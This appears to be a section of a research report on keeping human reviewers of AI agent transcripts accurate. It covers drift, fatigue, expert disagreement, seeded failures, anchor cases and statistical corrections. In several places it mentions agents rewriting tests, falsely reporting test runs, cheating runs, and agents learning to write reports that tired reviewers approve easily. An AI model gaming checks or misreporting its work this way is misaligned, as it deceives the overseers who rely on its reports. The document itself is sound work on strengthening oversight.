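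A reviewer's standards can change without improving. After reading hundreds of vague progress reports, for example, a reviewer may have just stopped minding them. A reviewer who has learned something should be able to state the new rule and defend it with a reason that doesn't depend on what they have read lately, such as the harm to a user who relies on rewritten tests. They should also be willing to apply the rule to old transcripts, so if they pass vague reports today, they should no longer agree with the flags they put on similar reports in March.

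Applying a new rule to old cases also keeps failure rates comparable. Suppose the team found 10 failures in 500 transcripts in March, and 30 in 500 in June under a revised rule. When the team rereads March's transcripts under the new rule, it finds 25 failures, so the rate rose from 5% to 6% rather than tripling, as the original counts suggested. The team has to reread all of March's transcripts, not just the flagged ones, because the 15 extra failures were all in transcripts that reviewers had passed. It also has to number each version of the rubric and record which version reviewers used for each verdict.

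Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) had to repair a standard in this way in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*. They sent 15 models the same 30 messages from a simulated user sliding into psychosis. Four psychology students marked when each model first advised the user to stop the conversation and seek professional help. Their agreement was very poor (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.17) because some counted any recommendation of treatment, while others counted only explicit advice to stop talking to the chatbot.

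The researchers split the flag into those two behaviours and judged the flagged replies again. A second coder checked a random fifth. Kappa was 0.90 for advice to stop using the chatbot and 0.68 for recommending professional help. The clearer definition therefore removed most of the confusion, but in every remaining disagreement the second coder applied the stricter standard.

AI judges need the same record-keeping. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates an unannounced policy change by having the same model score the same kind of responses with a stricter prompt, which tells it to choose the lower of two adjacent scores when in doubt. Anyone who saw only the scores might conclude that the system under test had got worse. A team should therefore save the judge's prompt and model version along with the rubric.

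### Repeated exposure to disturbing material

Some evaluators spend their days reading threats, sexual abuse or instructions for self-harm. Most of what is known about the effects comes from content moderators, who remove such material from social media. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. Ruth Spence and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 200 moderators and found that those who saw distressing content more frequently also reported more psychological distress. This is consistent with the content causing the distress, though a survey at one point in time can't prove it.

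Red-teamers may face an additional strain because they help produce the material. To test whether a model will assist an abuser, someone has to write as the abuser would, sometimes for a whole conversation. In *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), Sachin Pendse and colleagues argued that employers should treat this as a workplace safety problem. They proposed methods based on how actors and therapists recover from similar work, but did not test whether those methods help red-teamers.

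Much less is known about what exposure does to judgment. Repetition can weaken a person's response (habituation) or strengthen it (sensitisation). Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that the first annotator became sensitised, though an irritating phrase is very different from a description of child abuse. A habituated reviewer might grade a graphic answer as mild, and a sensitised one might grade a mild answer as severe. A distressed reviewer might also skim. Surveys of moderators' health can't show which of these happens.

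In a working review operation, Sowmya Karunakaran and Rashmi Ramakrishnan (2019) found that showing images in grey reduced the emotional impact on moderators, while blurring them completely made the work difficult. Neither method helps with text. Limiting each person's share of the worst material is a reasonable way to protect their health, whether or not it keeps their verdicts steady. The team can check the verdicts by repeating cases, but it should repeat only a few, because each one adds to the exposure.

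### Which remedies have been tested?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They also warn of a feedback loop in which agents trained on tired people's approvals may learn to write reports that are easy to approve. This is a position paper, so they don't test their proposals, but other research bears on several of them.

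| Proposal | How it would work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced breaks | Reviewers stop after a set time | Tested on clock watching, with good results; indirect evidence from radiology |
| Rotation | Reviewers switch tasks, or alternate between working with and without AI | Untested here; a change of task may not work as well as rest |
| Shifts | Several people share a long or high-stakes task | Untested here; a handover could lose context |
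| Planted errors | A missed error triggers a break, rotation or retraining | Known targets improve detection in screening experiments, often with more false alarms; the trigger is untested |
| Tracking review time and disagreement | Faster reviews or fewer objections suggest fading attention | Ambiguous, because practice also makes people faster |
| Tracking requests for evidence | Reviewers who ask for nothing more as stakes rise may have stopped checking | New proposal, untested |

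Breaks have the best support. When Mackworth let people alternate half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, the decline largely disappeared. Mou and colleagues also describe a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists. Over the working day, their drafts grew less similar to the final versions that senior staff had reviewed. Similarity partly recovered after midday breaks, but less so towards the end of the week. However, similarity to a final report is an imperfect measure of accuracy, and nobody assigned the breaks at random. Neither study shows how long a transcript reviewer can work well. To find out, a team would have to compare accuracy on seeded items early and late in its own sessions.

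Signs of fatigue are harder to interpret. The annotators described earlier, who labelled dialogues for weeks, also became faster, but their agreement barely changed. In a 2017 study of medical software, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians accepted fewer alerts as they received more of them, especially repeated ones. They found no sign that clinicians became less likely to accept a new alert just because time had passed. A reviewer who starts to dismiss a monitor's flags may therefore be reacting to repetitive false alarms, which a break would not fix. Mitchell and colleagues add that tracking these signs is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to whatever is measured, for instance by leaving a transcript open for longer.

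The most direct tool against slow changes in severity is a set of anchor cases, the repeated items with known answers described earlier. Unlike hidden repeats, which compare reviewers' judgments with their own earlier ones, anchors compare them with a fixed reference. Reviewers can also study a few anchors before a session to remind themselves of the standard, but the team then needs different anchors to measure drift.

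Small sets of anchors detect only large shifts. A team needs at least six changed verdicts, all in the same direction, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation (six changes would all go the same way by chance about 3% of the time). If a reviewer's standard has moved enough to alter one verdict in twenty, the team would need about 120 anchors to see six changes. It needs fewer if the anchors are borderline transcripts, because a small shift changes more of those verdicts. When the team revises its rubric, it must settle the anchors' verdicts again. Otherwise it will mistake reviewers who follow the new rule for reviewers who have drifted, and retrain them to apply the old one.

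Mou and colleagues instead tried software that gives a person fewer cases when their accuracy falls. They simulated people whose accuracy followed the curves of the three image annotators. Their system's decisions were correct 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more often than those of a system that ignored time. Gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' real answers, though one annotator's gain was too uncertain to confirm. But the software had learned each person's curve in advance, and the AI that took over the extra cases was good at the task. A safety team would rarely have such a record of its reviewers, and it may be relying on them to catch what the AI misses.

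## What can evaluators be calibrated to when experts disagree?

Anchor cases keep a standard steady only if somebody knows the right verdict for each one. In the billing case, a complete log shows the right verdict. But experts may disagree about whether a chatbot replied well to someone in distress, and no log will show who is right. An evaluator judging that reply can still give calibrated probabilities if the team has decided what the probabilities are about.

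### What "80%" can refer to

Evaluators can be calibrated to any of four targets: a checkable fact, a later outcome, the verdict of a reference panel, or the distribution of views in a population.

| Target | Example of an 80% judgment | When such judgments are calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact | There is an 80% chance that the agent never ran the tests | Complete logs show no test run in 80% of these cases |
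| Later outcome | There is an 80% chance that this code change will cause a fault within 30 days | Faults follow 80% of these changes |
| Panel verdict | There is an 80% chance that our three experts will call this report misleading | The experts call 80% of these reports misleading |
| Distribution of views | 80% of adult users would find this reply offensive | On average, 80% of the users asked find these replies offensive |

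The last judgment is an estimate of a share, so a team can check it on a single reply by asking enough people. A team can check the others only across many cases. Judgments about later outcomes are also harder to check because a team that takes a warning seriously will fix the code and never learn whether the fault would have occurred.

The right probability for an evaluator to give a reply depends on what the evaluator is predicting. Suppose 80% of the experts in a field would call the reply a failure. If a team picks three of them at random and takes the majority verdict, the chance that the panel calls it a failure is about 90%. With five experts, it is 94%. An evaluator who answers 80% is therefore underconfident about the panel's verdict, even though 80% is the correct share of experts in the field.

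### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts on mental health agree well enough to provide a standard. Four AI models each answered 90 invented messages from users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions or ADHD. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes reviewing the rating scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences. They then rated all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model wrote each one. One factor, "boundaries", measured how clearly the reply explained the AI's limits.

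The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the replies. Researchers usually call values below 0.40 poor. The table also gives Krippendorff's alpha.

| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 0.09 | 0.22 | −0.20 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 0.37 | −0.01 |
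| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| Practical next steps | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, but replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations caused just as much disagreement. The psychiatrists' ratings deviated by an average of 0.60 points on replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 on replies about ADHD. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small on a five-point scale.

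### Was the disagreement random?

The psychiatrists differed consistently in how strict they were. Expert A's ratings averaged 4.19, Expert B's 3.76 and Expert C's 3.64. The gap was widest on boundaries, where C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, while A gave scores of 3, 4 and 5.

In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different clinical approach. Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make them close the chat. Expert C stressed cultural context. Expert C also gave high marks for boundaries only when the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, while Expert A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement came from coherent but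 incompatible principles rather than from careless rating.

The evidence supports that conclusion for boundaries but is weaker for the other factors. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so nobody knows how often they would have contradicted themselves. The ICC also falls when the replies are similar in quality, much as kappa falls when failures are rare. The paper describes its harm scales in two ways, so it is unclear whether C, whose harm ratings averaged above 4.7, considered the replies more dangerous than the other two psychiatrists did, or less.

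The negative alpha for boundaries is also less striking than it looks, because a constant difference in strictness between raters is enough to make alpha negative. If one rater gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be about −1, although neither had ranked any reply above another. Jafari and colleagues take the negative alpha to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low, but alpha can be negative without that pattern.

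Part of the dispute over boundaries could have become a question of fact. Evaluators can easily check whether a reply mentions that it comes from an AI, and could be almost certain of the answer. The psychiatrists would still have disagreed about whether a reply has to mention this, because that is a question of values. Sterna and colleagues separated the two kinds of question when their coders disagreed about what counted as advice to seek help.

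### Experts who disagree with themselves

Pandita and Homan (2026), in *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation*, point out that people disagree with each other and sometimes, over time, with themselves. This is a problem for any calibration target made up of opinions. In the study of annoying phrases, if a team had used the first annotator's original labels as the answer key, that annotator's later labels would have been marked wrong almost a quarter of the time.

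An expert's inconsistency limits how certain anyone should be about that expert's verdict. Suppose an expert would call a particular transcript a failure on nine days out of ten. Two verdicts from different days would match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). An evaluator predicting the verdict should put the probability of "failure" at 90%, and careful reading could not justify 99%. Drift in the expert's standard makes prediction harder still, but an expert with a steady standard can also waver on close cases. Giving the expert some transcripts a second time, without saying so, would show how inconsistent the expert is.

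### How many raters?

Teams commonly collect three to five ratings per item. Pandita and Homan trace this number to research on training AI models, not on evaluating them. So few ratings are far from enough to measure a distribution of views. If four out of five raters call a reply unsafe, the share of the population who would do so could be between about 28% and 99%. If 98 out of 123 do, the range is about 72% to 86%. In one dataset, DICES, the same 123 people judged the safety of 350 conversations with AI.

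Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used DICES and two other datasets to study how many ratings it takes to show that one model is better than another. They simulated a model whose answers followed the human ratings and a worse one with some answers randomly changed. They then looked for the smallest total number of ratings that reliably revealed the difference, and the best way to divide those ratings between items and raters.

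Someone who is strict about one comment is likely to be strict about the next, so a few people rating many items provide less information than the number of ratings suggests. On one measure that compares whole distributions of ratings, the best number of raters per item in DICES was 40 when the simulation ignored who gave each rating. When the simulation accounted for the same people rating every item, the best number rose to 100, the most the researchers tried. On a dataset of social media comments, the best number rose from 9 to 20. Earlier work that Pandita and Homan describe found that about 1,000 ratings, with more than ten raters per item, would be enough, but it treated ratings of different items as independent.

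The answer also depends on what the team compares. When Pandita and colleagues compared only majority labels on the social media comments, using one rater per comment and more comments worked best. All these figures are for comparing two models, so they don't show how many experts a team needs to settle a single disputed transcript.

### Noise or information?

Researchers disagree about what to do with conflicting ratings. On the traditional view, raters disagree because they misunderstand the scale or overlook evidence, so training them and averaging their ratings should bring the result closer to the truth. Supporters of "perspectivism", such as Federico Cabitza, argue that people often disagree because they see the matter differently, and that a majority label destroys this information. Under majority labeling, a reply that offends 51% of people gets the same label as one that offends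 everybody. Pandita and Homan add that disagreement is linked to people's identities and beliefs, so majority votes may repeatedly overrule the same minority.

Each view suits some targets better than others. If two evaluators disagree about whether an agent ran the tests, one of them is wrong, and keeping both opinions has little value once someone finds the log. If they disagree about whether a chatbot must mention that it is an AI, rereading the reply won't settle it. A team that can't tell which kind of disagreement it has can give both evaluators the same missing facts and ask them again later. If they now agree, the disagreement was about evidence. If each repeats their earlier verdict, they probably have different standards.

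### How feedback can teach conformity

Feedback based on majority labels can hide a difference in standards. Suppose a panel of three labels 100 replies to distressed users. Every reply recommends professional help, but none mentions that it comes from an AI. Two members accept this omission, as Expert A would, and the third objects, as Expert C would. The majority label is "acceptable" for all 100.

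A new evaluator who shares C's standard fails the first 20 replies with 90% confidence and is marked wrong each time. The evaluator then starts passing such replies and gets the other 80 right. Accuracy rises from 0% on the first 20 to 100% on the rest, and a calibration curve would show a similar improvement. But the evaluator has learned only what the majority thinks, not whether the missing reminder harms users. If the panel had contained two people like C and one like A, the same training would have taught a new evaluator who agreed with A to fail every reply.

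The team also loses information. A third of the panel objected to these replies, but once the panel has trained its successors, the records will show almost unanimous approval.

To avoid this, a team can ask evaluators both whether they consider the reply a failure and how likely the panel is to call it one. It can then give feedback on the second answer without pressing evaluators to change the first. Pandita and Homan describe a study that collected similar pairs of answers, in which people said whether a text offended them and whether they thought it would offend people with other political views.

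### Training people to share a standard

Sometimes a team needs its evaluators to apply one standard, for instance when it compares failure rates between models. The best-known method for teaching a shared standard is frame-of-reference training, which Bernardin and Buckley proposed in 1981 for people who rate employees. The trainer explains the scale and shows examples of performance at each level. Trainees then rate practice cases, give their reasons, compare their scores with experts' scores, and discuss the differences.

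For misleading reports by agents, the examples might be an accurate summary, one that leaves out a minor problem, and one that claims a test run that never happened. *Teaching raters to see*, an article on training assessors in the health professions, lists comparing neighbouring levels as a typical exercise. Written examples alone may not be enough. In *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of people who work with search dogs, a list of examples failed to help at least some raters.

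Two meta-analyses found that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) reports their average effects as d = 0.83 (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) and d = 0.50 (*Rater training revisited*, Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012). Since d is measured in standard deviations, an effect of 0.50 means the average trained rater is more accurate than about 69% of untrained raters. The lower figure is probably the better guide because the later review covered more than four times as many studies. Roch and colleagues also found that the training improved some kinds of accuracy more than others.

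In this research, "accuracy" usually means closeness to scores that experts have given, so the training can be no better than the expert panel. *Rater training* tested the parts of the method separately. Practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings improved it further. Explaining the standard made raters agree more with each other but made them no more accurate than a control group.

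The psychiatrists' 90-minute session contained many of the same elements, but their ratings still diverged. There was no untrained group for comparison, so the session may have helped somewhat. *Workplace-based assessment*, a study of how raters in medical education judge performance, suggests that rater training often disappoints because it ignores the ideas about good performance that raters bring with them. Frame-of-reference training makes those ideas explicit and tries to replace them with shared ones. Jafari and colleagues would instead have experts declare their clinical approach before rating, and would report the ratings separately for each approach.

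### Settling disputed cases

Adjudication means that someone else decides the cases on which the first raters disagree. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting AI systems that look up documents before they answer, used it to classify papers. Two annotators coded each paper, and a third reviewer settled disagreements. On the main set of categories, the annotators agreed 89.8% of the time (kappa 0.87), leaving about 10% of the decisions to the third reviewer. The published data include both original answers wherever the annotators recorded a disagreement. Adjudication suits this task because the reviewer can check the paper for what the annotators missed.

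Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would work for their psychiatrists. Long discussions might make the experts conform to the group, and a ruling would require one of them to abandon a defensible clinical philosophy. Adjudication also assumes that a correct answer exists, but as Expert B remarked, there is no blood test for a good response.

These are strong reasons not to treat an adjudicated verdict as the truth, but weaker reasons not to adjudicate, because a company still has to decide whether its chatbot must mention that it is an AI. Someone with the authority can choose a rule, and evaluators can learn to predict how it applies. The record should describe the rule as a policy choice, so nobody later mistakes it for a finding about what helps patients.

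### What wargames suggest about keeping records

Wargame umpires have a similar problem, since nobody can look up whether an imaginary attack would have succeeded. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, collects practices from wargaming handbooks that might improve AI evaluation. Umpires record the reason for each ruling and the assumptions behind it. Panel members estimate the odds independently and reveal their estimates together, so nobody can follow the first speaker. The panel uses the median and records how far apart the estimates were. Some methods let people vote "not sure" and count those votes as a result in their own right.

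When reviewers disagree about a transcript, a team could keep the verdict and reasons each reviewer gave before any discussion. The adjudicator could add whether they settled the disagreement by finding evidence a reviewer had missed or by choosing between two standards. Only in the first case did a reviewer make a mistake that feedback should correct.

Epstein tested some of these ideas with AI judges rather than people. The judges rated the difficulty of each of 378 actions in a game, and a fixed die roll then determined whether the action succeeded. When the same judge rated the actions again, 3% to 6% of the outcomes changed if it had started from the rulebook's difficulty and adjusted it, compared with 14% to 16% if it had set the difficulty freely. Starting from a rule made the AI judges more consistent, but the test couldn't show whether it made them more accurate, because the actions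 had no correct outcomes.

Recording disagreement was less useful than expected. A panel of four AI judges overturned the rulebook's outcome about as often when its members largely agreed as when they differed widely, and no judge chose "not sure" in 1,511 rulings. Jafari and colleagues recommend reviewing a case more carefully when experts disagree. That may be sound advice for human experts, but a team shouldn't assume it works for a panel of AI judges.

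Totals can also hide disputes. The panel changed 40 of the 378 outcomes, but because the changes went in both directions, the number of successful actions rose by only 8. Two review teams could report almost the same failure rate while disagreeing about many of the transcripts. Epstein therefore wants evaluations to state how many rulings each conclusion depends on. One finding from the game depended on only 15 rulings, and it appeared at a different rate each time a judge repeated its rulings. A safety team could report how many of the verdicts behind a result were disputed. It could also recalculate the result under each side's standard, as METR did when it published GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon under three ways of counting the cheating runs.

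## How can a review team combine training, checks and correction?

Feedback, reflection and anchor cases all aim to change how the reviewer judges. A team can also use a formula to correct the reviewer's numbers afterwards. Like training, this requires known answers. It solves a narrower problem than training does, but it works immediately and the reviewer doesn't have to learn anything.

### Correcting one reviewer's probabilities

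The same line that described the shape of an evaluator's errors can also repair them:

log-odds(corrected) = α × log-odds(stated) + β

The team fits α and β on transcripts with known answers, then applies them to the reviewer's other probabilities. If α is 0.5 and β is 0, the correction halves the log-odds, which is the same as taking the square root of the odds. A stated probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 0.75. Similarly, 0.99 becomes 0.91 and 0.1 becomes 0.25, while 0.5 doesn't change. A positive β raises every corrected probability, and a negative β lowers them.

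Correction doesn't improve discrimination, because the reviewer's transcripts stay in the same order of suspicion as long as α is positive. But it can replace some kinds of training. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, the novices who learned from an overcautious AI mainly toned down all their probabilities, which a fitted formula could have done for them.

Training still matters because reviewers act on their own certainty before any formula can correct it. A reviewer who wrongly feels sure that a transcript is fine will stop reading it. The team can lower the reviewer's stated confidence afterwards, but that won't recover the evidence the reviewer would have found by reading on.

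The right β also depends on how common failures are, for the same reason that heavy seeding distorts a reviewer's probabilities. If the formula corrects a stated 0.9 to 0.75 on a test set where half the transcripts are failures, equally strong evidence gives a probability of only about 7% in a queue where 2.6% are failures. Fitting the formula on checked transcripts from the queue is safer, once there are enough of them.

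### Correcting a failure rate

A different correction applies to the share of transcripts that a team flags. Suppose the team flags 5% of its transcripts, and known cases show that it flags 80% of failures and 3% of sound transcripts. Then:

true failure rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (hit rate − false alarm rate)

The corrected failure rate is (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or about 2.6%. Of every 2,000 transcripts, 52 are failures, and the team flags 42 of them along with 58 sound transcripts.

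Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, trace this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen and apply it to AI judges. They tested it by having an AI judge predict human votes on which of two chatbot answers was better. The judge's raw win rates for six models were biased, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

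The formula works even if failures are much more common among the known cases than among the real ones, provided the judge's hit and false alarm rates are the same in both. That assumption is reasonable for software that scores each case separately, but poor for people, who tend to flag less when failures are rare. A team therefore has to measure its hit rate with seeded items in the ordinary queue, rather than with a test in which half the cases are failures.

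When failures are rare, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the false alarm rate were 2% instead of 3%, the same flags would imply a failure rate of 3.8%, and if it were 4%, they would imply 1.3%. A ten-point error in the hit rate would move the estimate only to 2.3% or 3.0%. Even when the false alarm rate is measured on 500 transcripts known to be sound, a result of 3% has a margin of about 1.5 points, so the failure rate could be from about 0.7% to 4.5%.

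A team that checks all its flags can avoid this problem because it doesn't need to know the false alarm rate. If colleagues confirm 42 of the 100 flags and the hit rate is 80%, the number of failures is 42 / 0.8, or about 52.

### Combining several reviewers

Averaging several reviewers' probabilities for the same transcript cancels some of their random errors, but the average is often too cautious. Suppose half of all transcripts are failures, and two reviewers each give the same transcript a 75% chance of being a failure, or odds of 3 to 1, based on separate evidence. Their combined evidence gives odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, but the average is still 75%. If both had relied on the same evidence, 75% would be right. The team usually doesn't know how much evidence its reviewers share, so it has to learn how far to adjust the average from transcripts already known to be failures or not.

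Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested such adjustments in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, using DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants looked for the cancer-associated white blood cells described earlier, which appeared in 20% of the unlabelled images. A third of the images they saw were seeded items with feedback. Some participants gave yes-or-no answers and others gave probabilities.

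When the seeded items also contained 20% cancer-associated cells, individuals missed 35% to 40% of these cells in the unlabelled images. Correcting each person's probabilities with the log-odds formula raised misses to about 60%, mostly because only a probability above 50% counted as a "yes". Someone with moderate ability who is looking for something rare should seldom be more than 50% sure of having found it. A team that corrects its reviewers' probabilities should therefore set its threshold for flagging below 50%.

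Epping and colleagues then averaged nine corrected probabilities per image. The average was much too low for many cancerous cells. In one example, about three-quarters of the images with averages between 29% and 43% showed a cancerous cell. After a second correction, of the average itself, the group missed about 9% of the cancerous cells, compared with 28% for majority votes among nine yes-or-no answers. It raised false alarms on about 3% of the other cells. This was a favourable test, because the researchers had split the seeded and unlabelled images at random from a single collection. A review team's planted failures will differ more from its real ones.

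When most reviewers miss a kind of failure, adding reviewers to a majority vote makes the team miss it more often. If each reviewer independently catches 40% of such failures, a majority vote of three catches 35% and a majority vote of seven catches 29%. Epping and colleagues found this pattern in older data from students, who missed 51% of cancer-associated cells when these made up a tenth of the images. Taking a majority vote raised the miss rate, which rose further as more votes were combined.

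A team can also give better reviewers more weight. In Roger Cooke's "classical model", which analysts have used for questions such as volcanic hazards, experts first answer questions about quantities in their own field whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. Each expert's weight depends on how well calibrated and how informative these answers are, and experts with very poor calibration get no weight. In 26 of 33 studies since 2006, this method scored better than both equal weighting and one other method. Those scores came from the same questions that set the weights, which favors the method, but it also did better when researchers used some questions to set the weights and others to test them.

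Cooke's approach needs many known answers. If two reviewers have equal ability and each judges 62 known failures, their measured hit rates will still differ by at least ten points about one time in six. A new team should therefore start with equal weights. Asking reviewers to rank each other would be a poor substitute, because in the few studies that tried it, experts' rankings of each other conflicted with their measured performance.

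### Replacing a reviewer with a model of the reviewer

In 1970, Lewis Goldberg reported a way to correct judgments using formulas that imitate the people making them. As Kahneman and Klein describe it, 29 clinicians used personality test profiles from 861 independently diagnosed patients to judge whether the patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted the clinician's judgments from the test's 11 scales. When the clinicians and formulas judged new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

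The formula contains no information that the clinician lacks. Its advantage is that it always gives the same answer for the same profile, whereas people are inconsistent. A later meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth supported both the result and this explanation. A review team could record a few features of each transcript, such as whether the log contains a test run and whether the agent edited the tests, and fit a formula that predicts a reviewer's probabilities from them. The formula would remove the reviewer's inconsistency but reproduce any consistent mistake, such as trusting reports that sound confident. It would also leave out any feature the team didn't record.

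AI judges tuned to reproduce experts' labels are a modern tool similar to Goldberg's formulas. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes such judges at Forum AI, an organisation that evaluates AI systems on subjects such as news. The judge that decided whether answers on political topics were neutral scored 0.86 against the experts' consensus on F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1. Goldberg's formulas were more accurate than the experts, but this comparison can't show whether the AI judge was too, because it treated the experts' labels as the correct answers.

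### When a correction goes wrong

A correction assumes that the reviewer's errors stay the same. Suppose a reviewer's α is 0.5 in January, and by April feedback has made that reviewer well calibrated. The January formula still turns an estimate of 0.9 into 0.75, although 90% of the transcripts the reviewer rates at 0.9 are now failures. A team that trains its reviewers therefore needs to refit its corrections as their calibration changes.

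Reviewers may also change their estimates to offset the formula. Someone who knows that the formula turns 0.9 into 0.75 can write 0.99 to get 0.91. To avoid rewarding this, the team should score people on the probabilities they wrote, not on the corrected ones.

The answers treated as known may be wrong. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that recalibrating towards agreement among annotators can worsen calibration against the true labels. For example, if a panel accepts every false report that is written confidently, a formula fitted to the panel's verdicts will lower a reviewer's suspicion of those reports, even though the suspicion is correct.

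### One team's year

A hypothetical team of five reviews 2,000 agent transcripts a week. Each person reads 80 a day at about five minutes each, so the transcripts must be short or software must have marked the passages that matter. As in the calculation above, 52 of the 2,000 transcripts are failures. The team flags 42 of them and mistakenly flags 58 transcripts that are not failures. Colleagues outside the team check every flag against the full logs.

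In January the team decides what its probabilities refer to. It chooses a checkable fact, namely whether the full log contradicts the agent's closing report. Each reviewer then takes a baseline test of known failures and known sound transcripts. The number of failures to include follows from the margin of error the team will accept:

number of failures = 1.96² × hit rate × (1 − hit rate) / margin²

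For a hit rate of 80%, this gives a sample size of 62 with a margin of ten percentage points and 246 with a margin of five, because halving the margin quadruples the sample size. The team settles for 62 failures and 62 sound transcripts per person. The results give each reviewer a first α and a provisional β, and show which kinds of failure that reviewer tends to miss.

From then on, reviewers write down a probability for each transcript before they see the AI monitor's verdict or talk to anyone. The team considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm, so it flags every transcript with a corrected probability of at least 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%.

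Each week the queue also contains 16 seeded failures and 16 seeded sound transcripts. After four weeks, the team has reviewed 64 seeded failures, enough to estimate its overall hit rate to within about ten percentage points. Narrowing that margin to five points takes nearly four months. Each reviewer sees only about three seeded failures a week and needs 19 weeks to see the 62 required for a ten-point margin, so the team can assess itself monthly but each member only two or three times a year. The seeded items raise the share of failures in the queue only from 2.6% to 3.3%, which is too little to make failures seem common.

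Colleagues also check 25 randomly chosen passes a week. After a month, they have checked about 80 flags and 20 passes from each reviewer. That is enough flags to make a rough table for each reviewer of how often they were right at each level of certainty, but too few passes, so the team reports passes for all five reviewers together. Because colleagues check every flag but only one pass in 76, each checked pass has to count 76 times in any overall calibration curve.

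Once a month, the reviewers spend an hour on structured reflection about a few failures they missed. They choose misses that share a cue, so the lesson can help with later transcripts. They also include some similar-looking transcripts with no failure, since people who study only misses may just learn to flag more transcripts.

Every quarter, each reviewer judges the same 30 anchor cases, most of them borderline, and the team refits its corrections. The team's 150 verdicts are enough to detect a shift shared across the team that changes one verdict in twenty. With only 30 verdicts from a single reviewer, the team can detect only a shift that changes about one verdict in five.

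In July the developer replaces the model. The team runs a fresh baseline test on the new model's transcripts and repeats the old anchors. Suppose reviewers give the anchors the same verdicts as before but catch only 60% of the failures seeded in the new transcripts. The reviewers have probably not changed, and the new failures are harder to see. Colleagues still confirm 42 flags a week. With the old hit rate of 80%, the team would report 52 failures a week, the same as before. With the new rate of 60%, the estimate is 70, a third more.

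The table gives the extra hours for the year, assuming it takes half an hour to build a known transcript or check a real one. Each seeded item goes to all five reviewers at different times, so the time spent building it is spread across five reviews.

| Element | Extra hours a year | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline test in January, and a fresh one for the new model | 230 | Tested elsewhere as a measurement, on novices judging blood cells; retesting for a new model is untested |
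| Probabilities written before discussion | Almost none | Probabilities in place of yes or no: tested elsewhere. Writing them first: untested |
| Seeded items | 305 | Tested elsewhere, in visual search and blood cell labelling |
| Random checks of passes | 650 | Untested as a way to improve reviewers |
| Monthly calibration feedback | 30 | Tested elsewhere, with mixed results |
| Reflection on selected misses | 60 | Tested elsewhere, mainly for accuracy; a related exercise for people judging an AI's answers brought no reliable overall gain |
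| Anchor cases | 50 | Tested elsewhere, to detect drift in essay marking |
| Log-odds correction | A few | Tested elsewhere, on blood cells and forecasts |
| Failure-rate correction | A few | Tested on AI judges, not on human reviewers |

These add up to about 1,300 hours, which is 15% more than the 8,700 hours the team already spends reading. Checking the flags takes another 2,600 hours, but a team that acts on its flags has to do that anyway. Nobody has tested the whole combination on transcript reviewers or anyone else, and the parts may interfere with one another, as training does with a fixed correction.

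### How others do it

Forecasting tournaments have an easier task because every question eventually gets an answer, so the organisers don't need seeded items. Like the invented team, the Good Judgment Project recorded probabilities and trained its forecasters. Tournament researchers also correct the group's average. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* cites work from 2014 in which the log-odds formula, with β fixed at zero, improved the calibration of group forecasts about geopolitical events. Corrections of averages typically use an α above 1, which pushes the forecast away from 50%, whereas an overconfident individual's forecasts need an α below 1, which pulls them towards 50%.

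The order of correcting and averaging also matters. On one set of forecasts, correcting each person's probabilities and then averaging the log-odds gave Brier scores about 27% better than a plain average of the probabilities.

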